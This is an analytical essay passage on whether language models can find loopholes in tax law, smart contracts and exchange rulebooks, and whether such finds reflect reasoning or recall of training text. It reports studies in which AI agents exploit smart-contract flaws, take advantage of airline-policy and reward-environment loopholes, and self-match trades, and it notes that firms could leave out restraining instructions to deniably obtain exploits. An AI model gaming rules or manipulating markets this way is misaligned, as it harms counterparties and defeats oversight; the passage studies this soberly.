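Tax law is closer to an exchange's rulebook, because people write it in ordinary language and can disagree about what it means. Blair-Stanek and colleagues assembled 36 known tax-avoidance strategies, with the legal texts behind each. They asked models to fill in a missing step, or to devise a whole strategy from the client's circumstances, the goals and the legal texts. They found the models "generally mediocre", but OpenAI's o1-preview produced one strategy that appeared to be new and to work. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) notes that the researchers had predicted in 2022 that AI would devise new strategies from the text of tax authorities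 alone.

A tax lawyer had already narrowed that search by picking the relevant laws from hundreds of thousands of pages and cutting them down to the passages that mattered. The models were also bad at recognizing strategies that would fail. The researchers replaced one step in each strategy so that the strategy could not work, then asked the models whether it was still potentially viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 altered strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20, while an expert would have accepted none. On a blockchain, the agent can run a bad idea and see that it makes no money, but a tax strategy is not tested until an expert or a court examines it. Trading is somewhere in between, because a firm soon learns whether an order made money but may wait years to find out whether it was legal.

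### What the training text already contains

A model may succeed in these tests because its training text contained the answer. For a recent model, that text could include reports of attacks on smart contracts, amended laws, and accounts of Coscia's trial. If a model trained on such material proposes spoofing, it got the idea from published descriptions, much as a student would from a textbook.

The likelihood ratio used earlier can measure how much it matters whether a loophole was already published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that can work out the consequences of a rule finds 60 percent of loopholes, published or not, while a model that mainly repeats what it has read finds 55 percent of published loopholes and 5 percent of new ones. Finding a published loophole then has a likelihood ratio of 60/55, or about 1.1, in favour of the model that can reason. Finding a new one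 has a ratio of 60/5, or 12. The two new flaws found in the 2,849 contracts are therefore better evidence of reasoning than most of the 207 old ones.

| Test | The model's task | Could it have read the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Airline policy | Serve customers within the policy | Perhaps; cancelling and rebooking is an old trick |
| Real loopholes in Liu's environments | Get a high score | Yes, since people had found and closed them |
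| Old smart contracts | Find and exploit a flaw | Yes, in many cases |
| Contracts attacked after training, or not yet attacked | Find and exploit a flaw | Not that flaw, but probably similar ones |
| New tax strategy | Devise a strategy from selected laws | Apparently not |

Peng and colleagues built their 22 incidents to test this objection, because 36 of the 40 code collections in OpenAI's benchmark were old enough for models to have seen them. Agents still detected flaws in the new incidents. The best score was 65 percent, compared with 47.5 percent on the old audits, although an incident had only one flaw to find and an audit could have several. However, the flaws they recognised were largely familiar. All or nearly all of the agents caught the same six incidents, which involved well-known kinds of mistake such as missing access controls. Agents also relied on help from people, whose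 hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent in OpenAI's own experiments.

So far, language models seem better at recognising a known kind of gap in a new place than at inventing a new kind. Human traders' exploits are not always new either. Sarao used a trick that already had a name, and Trading Firm A may have copied its idea from other venues. A model that notices an old trick works under a new rule should get the same credit a quant would.

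The objection is stronger against using language models to interpret the trading record. If models spoof because they have read about spoofing, the record would predict their behaviour well, but only because they had learned from it, and it would be weak evidence about optimizers that had never read it. *Agentic Trading* (2026) adds that agents with similar training data may adopt similar strategies, so a thousand copies of one model that find the same gap should count as roughly one discovery. A cleaner test would give a model an ordinary trading job on an invented exchange, along with a rulebook that contains an unfamiliar gap. Liu's environments come close to this for other kinds of rules, but there doesn't seem to be a published version for exchanges.

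### Data, contacts and prosecution

Reading the rules would not have been enough for some of the exploits that people found. Direct Edge left Hide Not Slide out of its filed rules, and the firm that requested the order type had private trading records and extra orders to offer in return. A careful reader would have had a better chance of finding the alleged gap at Eurex, but would have needed a fast connection to the exchange to confirm that the trick worked.

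A firm could give a language model most of this, including its trading records, an email account and permission to send test orders. The Dutch regulator's account suggests that trading firms mostly use language models to read text instead. The missing data and contacts are therefore a good reason not to expect such discoveries from today's trading systems, but they don't show that the models couldn't make them.

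Legal risk is harder for a firm to transfer to a model, because a model can't go to prison for spoofing as a quant can. The firm can still be fined, so it has a reason to restrict the model, and the developer may have trained the model to refuse. In the experiments, a few words often made a large difference. One sentence reduced Sonnet's self-matches, and a clearer statement of purpose ended the airline loopholes. A firm that would rather not know about exploits could leave such sentences out and still truthfully say that it never asked for one.

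A firm can save a model's instructions and written reasoning, which would let investigators see whether anyone had asked for a loophole and when the idea first appeared. Choi and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model did, but the instructions would still show whether a person had directed the search.
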